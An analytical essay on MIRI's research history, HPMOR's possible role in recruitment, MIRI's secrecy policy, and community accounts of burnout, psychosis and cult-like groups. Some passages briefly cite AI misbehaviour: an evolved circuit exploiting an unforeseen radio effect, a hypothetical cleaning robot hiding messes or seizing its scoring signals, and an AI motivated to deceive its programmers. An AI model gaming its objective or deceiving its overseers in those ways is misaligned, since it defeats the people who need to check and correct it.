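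Soares and Fallenstein thought that when you face an exact copy of yourself, treating the copy's choice as fixed gives the wrong answer. But they had no general rule for working out what would happen if a program did something it won't actually do.

### Who wrote the papers

Most of this work was collaborative. *Logical Induction* had five authors, who in the shorter version thanked twelve people by name, including Yudkowsky, Christiano and Aaronson, as well as people from MIRI's summer fellows programme and two other groups. The earlier paper on self-referring probabilities had four authors, and the one on FairBot had six. Soares and Fallenstein wrote several of the agenda's supporting papers together, though Soares wrote some alone.

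MIRI as a whole kept to itself, and its leaders defended this. In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) quoted Anna Salamon, who led CFAR and sat on MIRI's board, praising MIRI for "sitting reclusively off by itself" and staring at basic concepts. Soares thought early scientific work had often come from solitary or isolated people, perhaps because they could develop a new way of looking at a subject without constantly translating it into everyone else's terms.

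MIRI's researchers seem to have been more insular than solitary, and to have liked being isolated together. According to MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), many of them spent the pandemic living and working in groups in the countryside. They found that research went faster, and MIRI considered leaving Berkeley partly for this reason.

### From reader to researcher

Readers of HPMOR usually had to pass several other stages of selection before doing this kind of work. CFAR's general workshops were often an early step. People who wanted to work on agent foundations could then apply for the MIRI Summer Fellows programme or an internship. In the summer of 2018, MIRI took 30 fellows and 6 interns.

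MIRI and CFAR ran AI Risk for Computer Scientists, a series of four-and-a-half-day workshops for programmers. Buck Shlegeris, who helped with MIRI's recruiting, admitted only people he thought were probably good enough for MIRI to hire, although the workshops had wider aims than hiring. MIRI also helped some skilled programmers take time off to retrain.

These programmes seem to have mattered to the people who attended them. In 2020, Open Philanthropy asked promising people which three influences had helped them most, and it sometimes had to divide the credit for an answer between two organisations. It did this most often because someone had named the summer fellows programme or the workshops for programmers, which MIRI and CFAR ran jointly.

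Selecting mathematicians would have produced a preference for theory even if HPMOR had no effect on anyone's taste. Suppose that 20% of interested readers are mathematicians, and that 80% of the mathematicians but only 20% of the others prefer theory. Among all these readers, the share who prefer theory is

$$0.2\times0.8+0.8\times0.2=0.32.$$

If three quarters of the people a programme admits are mathematicians, the share among them is

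$$0.75\times0.8+0.25\times0.2=0.65.$$

The programme has doubled the share of theorists without changing anyone's mind.

A change in MIRI's hiring provides a rough test of this explanation. According to Soares, before 2017 the only way MIRI knew to speed up its research was to hire a fairly unusual kind of mathematician. It then started work that needed programmers. By 2018 it was looking for people as good as Google's better programmers, and Soares told potential applicants they didn't need a PhD or "a halo of destiny".

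Soares still suggested HPMOR, among other things, to newcomers who found MIRI's outlook strange but thought they might come to share it. Its readers could now go into programming or mathematics, depending on which programme they entered. This suggests that the hiring criteria had more influence than the story on the kind of work recruits did. The evidence is imperfect, because Soares also wanted programmers who shared MIRI's taste for theory. He warned that anyone who wasn't excited by logical induction probably wouldn't like the new work either.

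### What the dates rule out

MIRI's interest in these questions predates HPMOR. By MIRI's own account, Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and the institute turned to alignment in about 2003.

| Period | HPMOR | MIRI's main work |
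|---|---|---|
| 2000 to about 2003 | | Speeding up AI |
| About 2003 to 2006 | | Alignment |
| 2006 to 2012 | Begins in February 2010 | Building communities concerned with reasoning and existential risk |
| 2013 to 2016 | Ends in March 2015 | Agent foundations and support for the new field |
| 2017 to 2020 | | Alignment research that relied heavily on programming |
| 2021 to 2022 | | Looking for better plans |
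| 2023 onwards | | Policy and communication |

Some of the problems are older still. The statistician I. J. Good recognised in 1950 that probability theory has trouble with people who don't know all of mathematics, and logicians were working on probabilities for mathematical sentences by the 1960s. HPMOR can't have originated the research programme, because the programme's founder had already been thinking about alignment for seven years and some of the problems dated from before he was born.

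HPMOR could have supplied people to work on agent foundations, which MIRI made its main focus in 2013. The story had begun three years earlier, and in 2012 Muehlhauser had called it one of the institute's best tools for reaching young mathematicians. Without those readers, MIRI might have started this work later or done less of it.

The claim that HPMOR's readers shaped the agenda fits less well with what happened after the story ended. MIRI shifted its main effort away from agent foundations in 2017, although about the same share of LessWrong's survey respondents came through HPMOR in 2024 as in 2012. If such readers had been what kept the theoretical agenda going, it should have lasted longer.

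A few people could still make a large difference at an institute as small as MIRI. In 2016 it planned a second agenda, on aligning machine-learning systems like the ones people were then building. It titled the 2014 agenda "Agent Foundations" partly to tell the two apart. According to *Agent foundations*, an entry in the personal wiki Issawiki, MIRI cancelled the machine-learning agenda when Jessica Taylor and Patrick LaVictoire left.

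Around the time MIRI was trying to staff both agendas, it recruited two researchers who would focus more on agent foundations. One was Mihály Bárász, whom Harms lists among the people HPMOR brought in. Two new researchers could help sustain that agenda, given that two departures could end the other. This is the best evidence in MIRI's history that HPMOR affected which problems people worked on, though it concerns one recruit, and MIRI might have found somebody else.

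### Other reasons for starting with theory

In 2014 alignment researchers had little to experiment on. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that without working designs for smarter-than-human AI, most of the work of aligning such systems was difficult if not impossible to begin. They chose questions they expected to matter whether those systems were ten or a hundred years away. This explains the early preference for theory well, but explains less about the years after 2016, when other researchers were already running relevant experiments on simple systems.

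A lack of money also limited what MIRI could do. In 2013 it was still appealing to HPMOR's readers for donations, and mathematical research is cheap. In 2020 it spent a little over $7.4 million and received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, which had strong reservations about its research. Soares wrote in 2018 that better finances had allowed MIRI to try new directions as well as the old ones. It hired programmers when it could afford them, as you would expect if a lack of money had been part of the reason for doing only mathematics.

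Yet MIRI didn't use the money to study the neural networks that were then transforming AI, because its leaders believed that testing such systems could never give enough confidence in them. Soares and Fallenstein illustrated the problem with a 2002 experiment in which researchers used a genetic algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. The algorithm instead turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio, which amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant would never have produced this solution. A superintelligent AI would presumably find many more possibilities that its testers hadn't imagined.

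Soares and Fallenstein wanted the kind of understanding that Claude Shannon brought to chess in 1950. Before Shannon, it wasn't obvious how a machine could play the game. Edgar Allan Poe had argued in 1836 that no machine could, since no move in chess follows necessarily from the position. Shannon described an ideal method of following every possible sequence of moves to the end and working backwards. No computer could do this, but programmers now knew what their shortcuts were approximating.

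The comparison is imperfect because Shannon knew the rules of chess, while Soares and Fallenstein had to guess which features of future AI would matter. The systems that companies later built look little like programs that search for proofs. Soares and Fallenstein also admitted that practice has come before theory in many fields, but they argued that this order is too dangerous when there might be no chance to recover from the first serious mistake.

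This argument is the best of the three explanations for what MIRI did after 2016, when experiments were possible and MIRI had money. HPMOR may have made readers more willing to take such an argument seriously, but the argument doesn't depend on the story.

### Experiments on simple systems

In June 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four co-authors, from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Their main example was a cleaning robot. It might knock over a vase because nobody told it not to, or cover up a mess to avoid seeing it. It might experiment with a wet mop near an electrical socket, or bring habits it learned in an office to a factory floor, where they would be dangerous. It also had to learn what people wanted even though they could check its work only occasionally.

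MIRI's agenda had included some of the same problems. Soares and Fallenstein wanted AI systems that have little unintended effect on the world, don't seize control of the observations used to score them, and ask for help when their training leaves a question open. So the disagreement was partly about what would count as progress on these problems. Soares and Fallenstein wanted definitions that would hold for any AI, however capable, while Amodei and his co-authors wanted problems that researchers could test on machine-learning systems already in use.

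One of those co-authors was Paul Christiano, who had worked on MIRI's theorems. The following year he and several colleagues trained a simulated robot to do a backflip. A person compared pairs of short video clips about 900 times and chose the better attempt each time, so nobody had to write down what a good backflip looks like. Researchers later applied the same method to language models, where it became a standard part of training.

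In 2018 Soares counted four teams dedicated to technical alignment problems: MIRI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and the safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. He recommended the other three as places to work, along with the "Concrete Problems" agenda. Even a newcomer who took MIRI's own advice could therefore choose experimental work by then, an option that a reader who finished HPMOR's early chapters in 2011 hadn't really had.

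### MIRI's programmers and the secrecy policy

In 2017, MIRI began a different kind of work, using programming to look for an entirely new basis for AI that people could understand from the start. Nearly all modern neural networks instead learn by gradient descent, which adjusts the network in small steps, each intended to reduce its errors. Soares and his colleagues wrote software to test their intuitions, much of it in Haskell, a programming language popular with people who like mathematical logic. MIRI also hired Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell developer.

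Soares acknowledged that this wasn't practical engineering and that the new algorithms wouldn't be sorting pictures of cats any time soon. MIRI had moved toward experiments, but its work was still not much closer to that of the rest of the field.

In November 2018 Soares announced that MIRI would keep most results private unless it specifically decided to release them. He explained the risk of publishing by comparing interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic, which gives an upper and lower limit for every answer, makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so a discovery like that would be safe to publish. Probability theory looked just as harmless for centuries, but it later helped people invent machine learning. Soares didn't think MIRI could tell in advance which kind of discovery it would make.

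He also thought that researchers came up with more ideas when they didn't have to worry about where those ideas might lead, and that explaining half-finished work took too much time. He expected the policy to make it harder to hire people, get criticism and attract donors, and he accepted those drawbacks. The unilateralist's curse is a reason to hold back a result that nobody can later take back.

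Because of the policy, MIRI's publications are a poor guide to what its staff were doing. In 2020 it published a good deal of new theory, including Scott Garrabrant's work on how to divide the world into an agent and its surroundings, and Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's work on reasoning when every hypothesis you can consider may be false. The programming that had been its largest focus remained private, so its papers made the institute look more theoretical than it was. MIRI warned that its public work wasn't representative.

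At the end of 2020, Soares wrote that the research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He couldn't say whether the problem was too hard, the theory was wrong or the team had carried it out badly. Progress had been too slow for the time he thought was left. In this case, a sense of urgency led MIRI to give up a long, speculative research project. MIRI remained just as contrarian, since its leaders were still pessimistic about most other people's plans and expected their own next steps to differ from what was popular elsewhere.

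### Policy and independent theorists

MIRI announced in early 2024 that policy and communication would probably take priority over research. It explained that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had been more impressive than some of its staff expected, and that politicians and the public had been more willing to listen. In an autumn 2023 poll of most of its researchers, the median estimate was that human-level AI was nine years away. MIRI's leaders no longer thought anyone was likely to solve alignment in time unless governments stopped the AI race.

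One staff member, Lisa Thiergart, disagreed in a footnote. She thought MIRI was better suited to research in the long run and wanted it to hire more people to do experiments.

The Agent Foundations team left MIRI that June to continue as independent researchers. According to MIRI, Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would produce significant results soon enough. MIRI considered keeping the team under its financial umbrella but decided to separate completely.

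A commenter who was helping the researchers find a new home said they hadn't yet agreed on a leader or a common agenda. The most likely arrangement was an organisation that would support people working on their own projects, which another commenter thought was better than pushing them to agree. So agent foundations may have become more solitary after 2024, because the main institution that employed its researchers had lost hope in it.

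MIRI has more money than it used to and does less research. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that its first fundraiser in six years brought in $3.4 million against a target of $6 million. MIRI then received $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor. For 2026, MIRI (2025) planned to help other people warn their own audiences about superintelligence and to work out in detail how governments could halt its development.

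According to its updates page, by autumn 2026 MIRI had started a news and analysis channel called AI StopWatch, published a memo on China's statements about governing AI, and begun giving away 1,000 electronic copies of the nonfiction book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The giveaway was meant to win support for a halt, whereas in 2012 MIRI's director had wanted to hand out chapters of HPMOR to find mathematicians.

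### Theory's share of the field

Grants are one way to estimate how much alignment research is theoretical, but they can mislead. In its April 2019 round, the Long-Term Future Fund recommended five grants to individuals for technical alignment research or training. Four were $30,000 grants to Turner and other conceptual researchers, and the fifth was $10,000 for someone to learn current machine-learning techniques. Theory therefore got 92% of the $130,000 total.

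Grants to organisations were more balanced. MIRI and Ought, a nonprofit that was trying out alignment ideas in real applications, each received $50,000. The fund's grants also left out nearly all the experimenters at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose employers paid them. A count based on grants to individuals would have made the field look far more theoretical than it was.

The same problem makes any estimate for 2026 rough. MIRI had about 20 research staff at the beginning of 2020, and only some of them worked on agent foundations. By 2025, Neel Nanda alone had mentored about 50 people in one branch of empirical research. A generous guess is that 50 people now work full-time on alignment theory and at least 500 do experiments, which would make theorists about one in eleven.

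A few recruits also matter less as the field grows. If ten of a field's 20 researchers are theorists, adding five more theorists raises their share from 50% to 60%. If 50 of 550 are theorists, adding five raises it from 9.1% to 9.9%. HPMOR's readers could plausibly have affected the balance between theory and experiment around 2013, but the same number of recruits would hardly affect it now.

AI may change the prospects of theory more than recruiting does. The commenter who was helping MIRI's former theorists had at first opposed the split, because the field might need such people ready for when AI could speed up their research. But systems that prove theorems are most useful once someone has stated the right theorem, and Soares thought that stating the alignment problem precisely was a large part of solving it.

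Soares and Fallenstein had made a similar point in 2014. Someone who knows probability theory can ask an AI for better approximations to it, while someone who doesn't can ask only for "good ways to revise how confident you are" and would have trouble judging the answer. They also thought it unsafe to leave the design of a correctable AI to a highly intelligent AI with reasons to deceive its programmers.

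## Accounts of urgency, burnout and distrust in the community

MIRI's leaders gave up their 2017 research plan partly because they thought time was running out. Several people who worked at MIRI, or lived among its supporters, have described what it was like to believe this. Some write about exhaustion, guilt and psychosis, while others say the belief motivated them. These accounts are good evidence of what happened to the people who wrote them but much weaker evidence of why, because people who were there disagree about the cause.

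### Taylor's years at MIRI

Jessica Taylor, who co-wrote *Logical Induction* with four others, worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, Taylor (2021) recalled turning down a machine-learning job at Google for a lower salary at MIRI because she thought alignment mattered more. She had already reached many of the ideas in the Sequences by herself, and liked the prospect of working with people who organised their lives around them. This sounds more like selection than influence, and she doesn't mention HPMOR. At first she enjoyed the work, which felt like a mathematical extension of the conversations she was already having with friends.

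The atmosphere changed in 2017, the year after DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players. A prominent researcher was telling people that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 15 years, and MIRI's leaders also began to expect it sooner. According to Taylor, they told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on, more than a year before MIRI announced that it would keep most results private. She wanted to write a blog post estimating when such AI would arrive, but people discouraged her, saying that discussing the question could make it arrive sooner. Someone in the community told her that if she doubted the short forecasts, she must think she was better at reasoning than Yudkowsky. She later added a note that Yudkowsky would strongly reject this way of arguing.

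Meanwhile she felt more and more responsible. She kept noticing ways other people weren't up to solving alignment, and concluded that it was "uniquely my job". Harry reasons much the same way in chapter 90, but a person can easily reach this conclusion without his influence, especially at an institute with few rivals.

In October 2017 Taylor had a psychotic episode. She had lost days of sleep and had taken psychedelic drugs to try to fix several deep psychological problems at once. She believed that she was evil and had destroyed large parts of the world with her mental powers, and for days she was afraid to move in case she hurt someone. Friends looked after her at home for a week and then sent her to a psychiatric hospital, and months of severe depression followed.

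Taylor thought the delusion grew out of her job. For more than a year, people had encouraged her to take seriously the idea that a blog post might help destroy the world. She asked whether it was surprising that she came to believe she could help destroy it by thinking. She also knew of at least three other people close to MIRI and CFAR who had spent time in psychiatric institutions. Even so, she didn't regret choosing MIRI and saw no reason to think Google or a doctorate would have been better for her.

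### What her colleagues confirmed and disputed

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, replied with a different explanation. He thought that most or all of the people affected had ties to Michael Vassar, who had once run MIRI and come to see it as corrupt, or to a splinter group around a blogger called Ziz LaSota. In Alexander's view, Vassar's circle made people paranoid about MIRI and encouraged them to take drugs. Vassar rejected this account when they talked, and Alexander added an update saying they agreed that a cluster of related psychoses had occurred in one part of the community around 2017, but that Vassar might not have been a central member of it. Alexander still suspected that some of Vassar's ideas had spread there and done harm without his intending it, which Vassar denied.

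Taylor answered in *Occupational Infohazards*, published that December. Before she talked much with Vassar, she had taken psychedelics and sensed that people around her were behaving harmfully. Two other people who had been psychotic and knew Vassar well said he wasn't the main cause. At least two former MIRI employees who had little to do with either Vassar or LaSota had also experienced psychosis. She guessed, with great uncertainty, that Yudkowsky and Soares had each contributed more than Vassar, though she thought the structure of the place mattered more than any individual. She put much of the blame on being told that she was extremely powerful and likely to do immense damage by default. Her job also required her to think about what the worst possible AI might do to people.

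LessWrong's readers seem to have preferred Alexander's explanation. Taylor's first post scored above 200 before Alexander commented. By December it had fallen to 61, while his comment stood at 382. Few voters can have known much about what had happened, so the scores mostly measure how plausible each story sounded to people who already trusted Alexander. For Taylor's second post, the site's moderators tried a system, described in *Experimental Two-Axis Voting*, that let readers rate a comment's overall merit separately from whether they agreed with it.

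The most useful reply came from a former colleague who was at MIRI for almost exactly the same period as Taylor and went through her claims one at a time.

| Taylor's claim | Her colleague's recollection |
|---|---|
| People near MIRI and CFAR had unusually many serious mental health problems | Probably true |
| MIRI's leaders pressed staff to expect powerful AI soon | True, but the leaders sincerely believed it |
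| Researchers weren't allowed to ask about each other's projects | There was some secrecy, but the colleague remembered no such rule |
| Staff thought MIRI and Yudkowsky were uniquely important | True of MIRI; Yudkowsky mattered most, but a couple of others together mattered more |
| The work made it harder to stay close to outsiders | Not for the colleague, who kept up with family and a dancing community |

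The colleague thought several of the breakdowns had scrupulosity, an anxious preoccupation with doing wrong, in common. The colleague also believed that MIRI and CFAR had harmed people by accident, citing how many burned out and left quickly, and that this was bad for the mission too.

Soares said that this matched his memory fairly well. He believed Taylor was reporting her experience honestly, but said they had regularly misunderstood each other. For example, when he talked about what "we" would need to do to make the future safe, he meant humanity, but she had apparently thought he meant MIRI. If he is right, part of the burden Taylor felt came from this misunderstanding. She edited her post to link to his correction.

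A staff member who had spent six years at CFAR and then MIRI said that Taylor's experience was very unlike their own, but that this didn't make hers false. When an anonymous commenter claimed that CFAR's staff looked down on outsiders as "normies", another staff member replied that their own friendships outside the community had grown stronger while they worked there.

People who disagreed about almost everything else agreed that MIRI's leaders felt great urgency and introduced some secrecy, and that several people in the same circle broke down at about the same time. They disagreed about what caused the breakdowns. Taylor's case can't settle the question because, within the same few months, she lost sleep, took drugs, spent time with people who distrusted MIRI and worked at a job that involved imagining disasters.

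### Brennan's explanation of the cult-like groups

The rationalist community has also produced perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs, some of which badly hurt their members. Ozy Brennan tried to explain why in an August 2025 essay, *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* Brennan belongs to the community and interviewed ten people connected with these groups or with its early days, including Brennan's former partners and the father of Brennan's child's best friend. These ties probably made the interviews franker but less detached than a stranger's would have been.

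The explanation has roughly six steps:

1. The Sequences seem to promise that anyone who learns to think properly can become brilliant and happy, and join the few people who will shape humanity's future.
2. This promise appeals most to people with serious problems, such as mental illness or nowhere to live. They are easier to mistreat and find it harder to leave.
3. Newcomers learn to distrust ordinary experts. Many then find that they can't do better by themselves, and look for someone who seems more right than the experts.
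4. The community admires people who follow an argument to its conclusion and act on it, even when the action is odd or breaks rules.
5. If AI may soon kill everyone, almost any sacrifice looks worthwhile. Most people can't get a job in AI safety, so they attach themselves to whatever project will take them, or try desperately to fix their own minds.
6. A group that lives together and spends its days analysing its members' feelings loses touch with anything that could show it was wrong.

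Taylor, whom Brennan interviewed, said of the third step, "They do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities." Alex Turner's early deference to high-status researchers was a much milder case of this.

Only the fifth step depends on believing that your group must save the world, although the first prepares people for it. The others could also happen in a group without that belief, such as a yoga school. It is easier to judge how much the fifth step contributes by looking at cases where people shared the belief and things turned out differently.

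One such case is Leverage Research, whose plan for saving the world rested on a theory of psychology. Some of its researchers came to believe that they could harm one another with something like demons. Among its many small teams, those with a goal in the outside world, such as launching a cryptocurrency, tended to stay fairly normal, while those that spent up to ten hours at a time "debugging" one another's minds did not. The teams had the same employer and much the same mission, so their daily work seems to have mattered more than how badly they wanted to save the world. The comparison is imperfect because Leverage disliked firing people and moved those who were struggling from team to team, which could have concentrated the trouble in a few teams.

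Mike Blume's experience also suggests that the belief isn't enough by itself to cause harm. He was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined Benton House, a group house for promising young rationalists. He would wake up tired and tell himself that "the lightcone depends on me getting out of bed" and learning to program. In the community's jargon, the lightcone is the whole future of the observable universe. This sense of responsibility did him good. He learned to program, and he now works as a programmer and gives money to AI safety and global health. But he also said that nobody can live that way forever, and that you eventually burn out on it.

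At Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival, one man used step five of this reasoning for his own benefit, with himself in place of AI. He convinced some members that he was a genius who would achieve extraordinary things once he stopped being depressed, and that they therefore could not spend too much time, money or care on him.

Brennan mentions HPMOR once, together with the Sequences, as early writing that emphasised a lone hero defying an uncaring world. That is a fair description of what an impatient reader might take from HPMOR, though McGonagall's apology to her students is hard to fit into it. Most of the work of saving the world is paperwork and small changes to code. Brennan thinks most rationalists adjust to this well, but that some want heroism as grand as the threat and can have it only in a group whose project is too vague to fail. None of the people Brennan quotes traces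 a group's behaviour to HPMOR.

Brennan associates healthy groups with activities such as learning to program, building a giant dome in the desert and writing papers for publication. The last example counts against research that outsiders can't check, including secret experiments, but not against theory in general, since strangers can look for mistakes in a published proof.

### Work, housing and money

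Brennan advises people to keep their work, housing and therapy separate. Leverage's researchers got all three from their employer, along with meals and transport, and met most of their friends through it. Some who left found themselves helpless.

The same overlap concerned Bloomberg Businessweek, whose investigation opens with Sonia Joseph's discovery of HPMOR. *Silicon Valley's OBSESSION with the AI APOCALYPSE* (Huet, 2023) placed effective altruism within a wider web of "thinking, funding, living, zealotry—and alleged abuse." If your landlord, your funder and your closest friends belong to the same small community, complaining about one of them can mean losing the others. A person Brennan interviewed said that people could have very good and very bad experiences in the same organisation, and that a major difference was whether they felt secure enough to push back or leave.

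All of this could happen without a heroic ethic, since actors and doctoral students also depend on a few powerful people who all know each other. But the ethic could make it worse if a victim believes that reporting a valuable researcher would harm humanity's chances. Taylor similarly described feeling intensely guilty about writing anything even slightly critical of MIRI, and worrying for months that she might ruin everything by not giving its leaders the benefit of the doubt.

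### The group around Ziz LaSota

The Zizians, a loose group of vegan anarchists around LaSota, are the most extreme case. Brennan reports links between the group and six violent deaths. Brennan acknowledges speculating about the explanation, because the group has no former members to interview. Brennan thinks members acted on an obscure version of decision theory under which you should always escalate when threatened, and that isolation and sleep experiments made it harder for them to notice anything wrong with this.

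The connection with heroic responsibility is looser. Someone who knew the group told Brennan that its ideas gave members a story in which they mattered and every action had great meaning. This made them feel powerful, but it also made them obsess over whether they were bad people. Both feelings resemble Harry's. But his principle doesn't require escalating every threat, and the Zizians' theories about the two halves of the brain have nothing to do with HPMOR.

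The Zizians are also a tiny group, and Ian Leslie writes in his newsletter, The Ruffian, that most rationalists are appalled by them. One man accused of a killing knew LaSota only through her blog. These cases provide almost no evidence of how HPMOR affected its typical reader.

### "Death with Dignity"

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky posted an essay on LessWrong titled "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". He wrote that humanity obviously wasn't going to solve alignment, or even try very hard, and that people should now aim to help it die with slightly more dignity. The essay ended by hinting that it was all a joke, but a MIRI colleague later explained, with Yudkowsky's approval, that the headline and the hint were jokes and the rest was serious.

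Yudkowsky measured dignity by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival. If $p$ is the probability that humanity survives, this is

$$D=\log_2\frac{p}{1-p},$$

so each doubling of the odds adds one unit, or bit. Going from a 1% chance of survival to about 2% adds one bit, and so does going from 50% to about 67%. The first improvement raises the chance of survival by one percentage point and the second by seventeen. People who count bits can therefore feel that they have achieved something even when the situation remains nearly hopeless. The choice between two projects with known effects stays the same, since whichever adds more bits also adds more probability. The new measure mainly changes how the work feels.

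In Harry's speech to Hermione, trying your best is no excuse. If the job is almost certainly impossible, a person who accepts this standard can expect only failure and guilt. Yudkowsky substantially revised the standard in 2022 by offering credit for partial progress, which is surprisingly close to giving credit for trying. He still considered it his job to do something about the end of the world. But he wrote that he had burned himself out to some degree when humanity's chances looked more like 50%, that he didn't regret it, and that he was now trying a little less hard, adding, "I can afford to be a little kind to myself about that."

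He also argued that expecting to fail makes desperate measures less tempting, because there is no reason to break a moral rule if breaking it won't save the world. Like Keltham, he wouldn't give up his ethics only to fail anyway. And he warned against betting on an unlikely assumption on the grounds that everyone is doomed if it's false, since people who do this rarely stop at one. Someone who makes three unrelated assumptions, each with a 10% chance of being true, is planning for a world that has a 0.1% chance of being real.

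Yudkowsky's essay answers one complaint about heroic responsibility, that it makes bad gambles look good, but the answer came late, twelve years after the first chapter of HPMOR. An imaginary questioner in the essay remarks that some of Yudkowsky's fans don't seem very safe to be around. He replies that he failed to teach them whatever he knows, and that he would have warned them not to try if he had known then what he knows now.

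Readers were divided, and some cited Harry in disagreeing with Yudkowsky, his author. One commenter didn't want to hear this from the man whose community had produced Harry, and proposed to make a plan, put on some anime music and get to work. Another wanted to be like the Harry who builds a rocket to escape from Azkaban. A third pointed out that Harry has magic and doesn't exist. Someone else replied that Yudkowsky had designed Harry to show what a rational hero should be like, so people could reasonably cite him as they would an essay. Seven years after the story ended, at least a few people worried about AI were still using Harry as a model. They looked to him for courage, and nobody in the exchange discussed what research he would do.

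*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepted the goal of improving the odds but found the phrase "death with dignity" depressing. It proposed "play to your outs" instead, a phrase from card games, where an "out" is a card that could still win you a losing hand. One reader said that Yudkowsky's essay had brought them to tears, and suggested that MIRI offer guidance on mental health. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* defended the essay as a remedy for paralysis. People who think that nothing they do has a decent chance of working often do nothing. They might lie in bed depressed, or spend a large tech salary on short-term pleasures, instead of doing whatever has the best chance. An aim they can achieve might get them moving again.

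Some of MIRI's researchers were less gloomy than the headline implied. The same colleague had surveyed them a year earlier, and the five who answered put the chance of disaster at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%.

In a discussion that MIRI published in November 2021, someone asked Yudkowsky what he would have other researchers work on, and he said he didn't know. He wanted to be able to run large, private machine-learning projects staffed by people he could trust. His colleague similarly recommended building teams that were excellent at experiments, so that they would be ready if someone made a breakthrough. Yudkowsky still thought that almost everyone in the field was avoiding the hard problems. Despite his despair, he had in mind work that needed a team and a lot of computers, rather than a return to solitary mathematics.

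### Advice against guilt

Much of the advice against overwork comes from people who also believe AI is dangerous. Brennan asks rationalists to tell newcomers honestly how likely they are to get a job in AI safety, and to stop treating people who can't get one as though their lives were pointless. Brennan also recommends having several friends outside the community, choosing projects where you can tell whether you are succeeding, and being more suspicious of an argument the longer and more abstract it is, especially if it leads to hurting someone.

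This advice would do the field very little harm. Guilt doesn't help people who can't contribute to alignment research, and those who can will probably contribute more over ten years than in two frantic ones. The advice is harder to follow for people who expect the world to end in five years.

Brennan wants rationalists to keep acting on their beliefs. They took COVID-19 seriously early, and were among the first to warn about AI, because they were willing to look foolish. A former member of Black Lotus, who had been stuck in a dead-end job, ended up running a team of a dozen people for sixteen hours a day and discovered that he was good at it. He acknowledged the abuse and still valued what he had learned. Taylor thought her own work was rare and important and had no problem with others thinking the same of theirs, but she objected to groups that claim to be special while hiding the information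 others would need to check the claim.

### Comparison with other demanding work

Most of these writers had an unusually bad or unusually good time. Someone who spent five uneventful years at MIRI has little reason to write about it. Even a complete set of accounts would need to be compared with accounts from other workplaces. One reader of Taylor's post said he could have found mental health problems tied to the company's story at the start-ups where he had worked.

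Other readers suggested comparing MIRI and CFAR with graduate school, which also involves long, poorly paid and loosely directed work. In a meta-analysis they discussed, 24% of 23,469 doctoral students had significant symptoms of depression, and 17% of a smaller group had significant symptoms of anxiety. Screening questionnaires identify about twice as many people as clinical interviews, so the true figures may be nearer 12% and 8.5%. At 12%, two or three researchers at an institute of 20 would be depressed at any given time, even if their beliefs about AI had no effect. One commenter guessed that people working on existential risk were worse off than doctoral students, and another guessed that they were about the same, but neither had data.

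Psychosis is much rarer than depression, so four people in psychiatric hospitals, counting Taylor, is more striking. Whether it is too many depends on how many people were in the circle she had in mind. Suppose that each year one young adult in 2,000 has a crisis this severe. Among 300 people over three years, the expected number is

$$300\times3\times\frac{1}{2000}=0.45,$$

and the chance of four or more is only about 0.1%. If the circle contained 3,000 people, the expected number is 4.5 and the chance of four or more is about 66%. Taylor counted people who had worked for MIRI alongside others who had only moved in the same social circle, and nobody knows how many people that circle included.

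Even a rate well above normal wouldn't show that the community's beliefs were responsible. Brennan says the promise of the Sequences attracts people who are already ill, traumatised or poor. To separate selection from influence, someone would have had to record newcomers' mental health when they arrived and follow both those who stayed and those who left.
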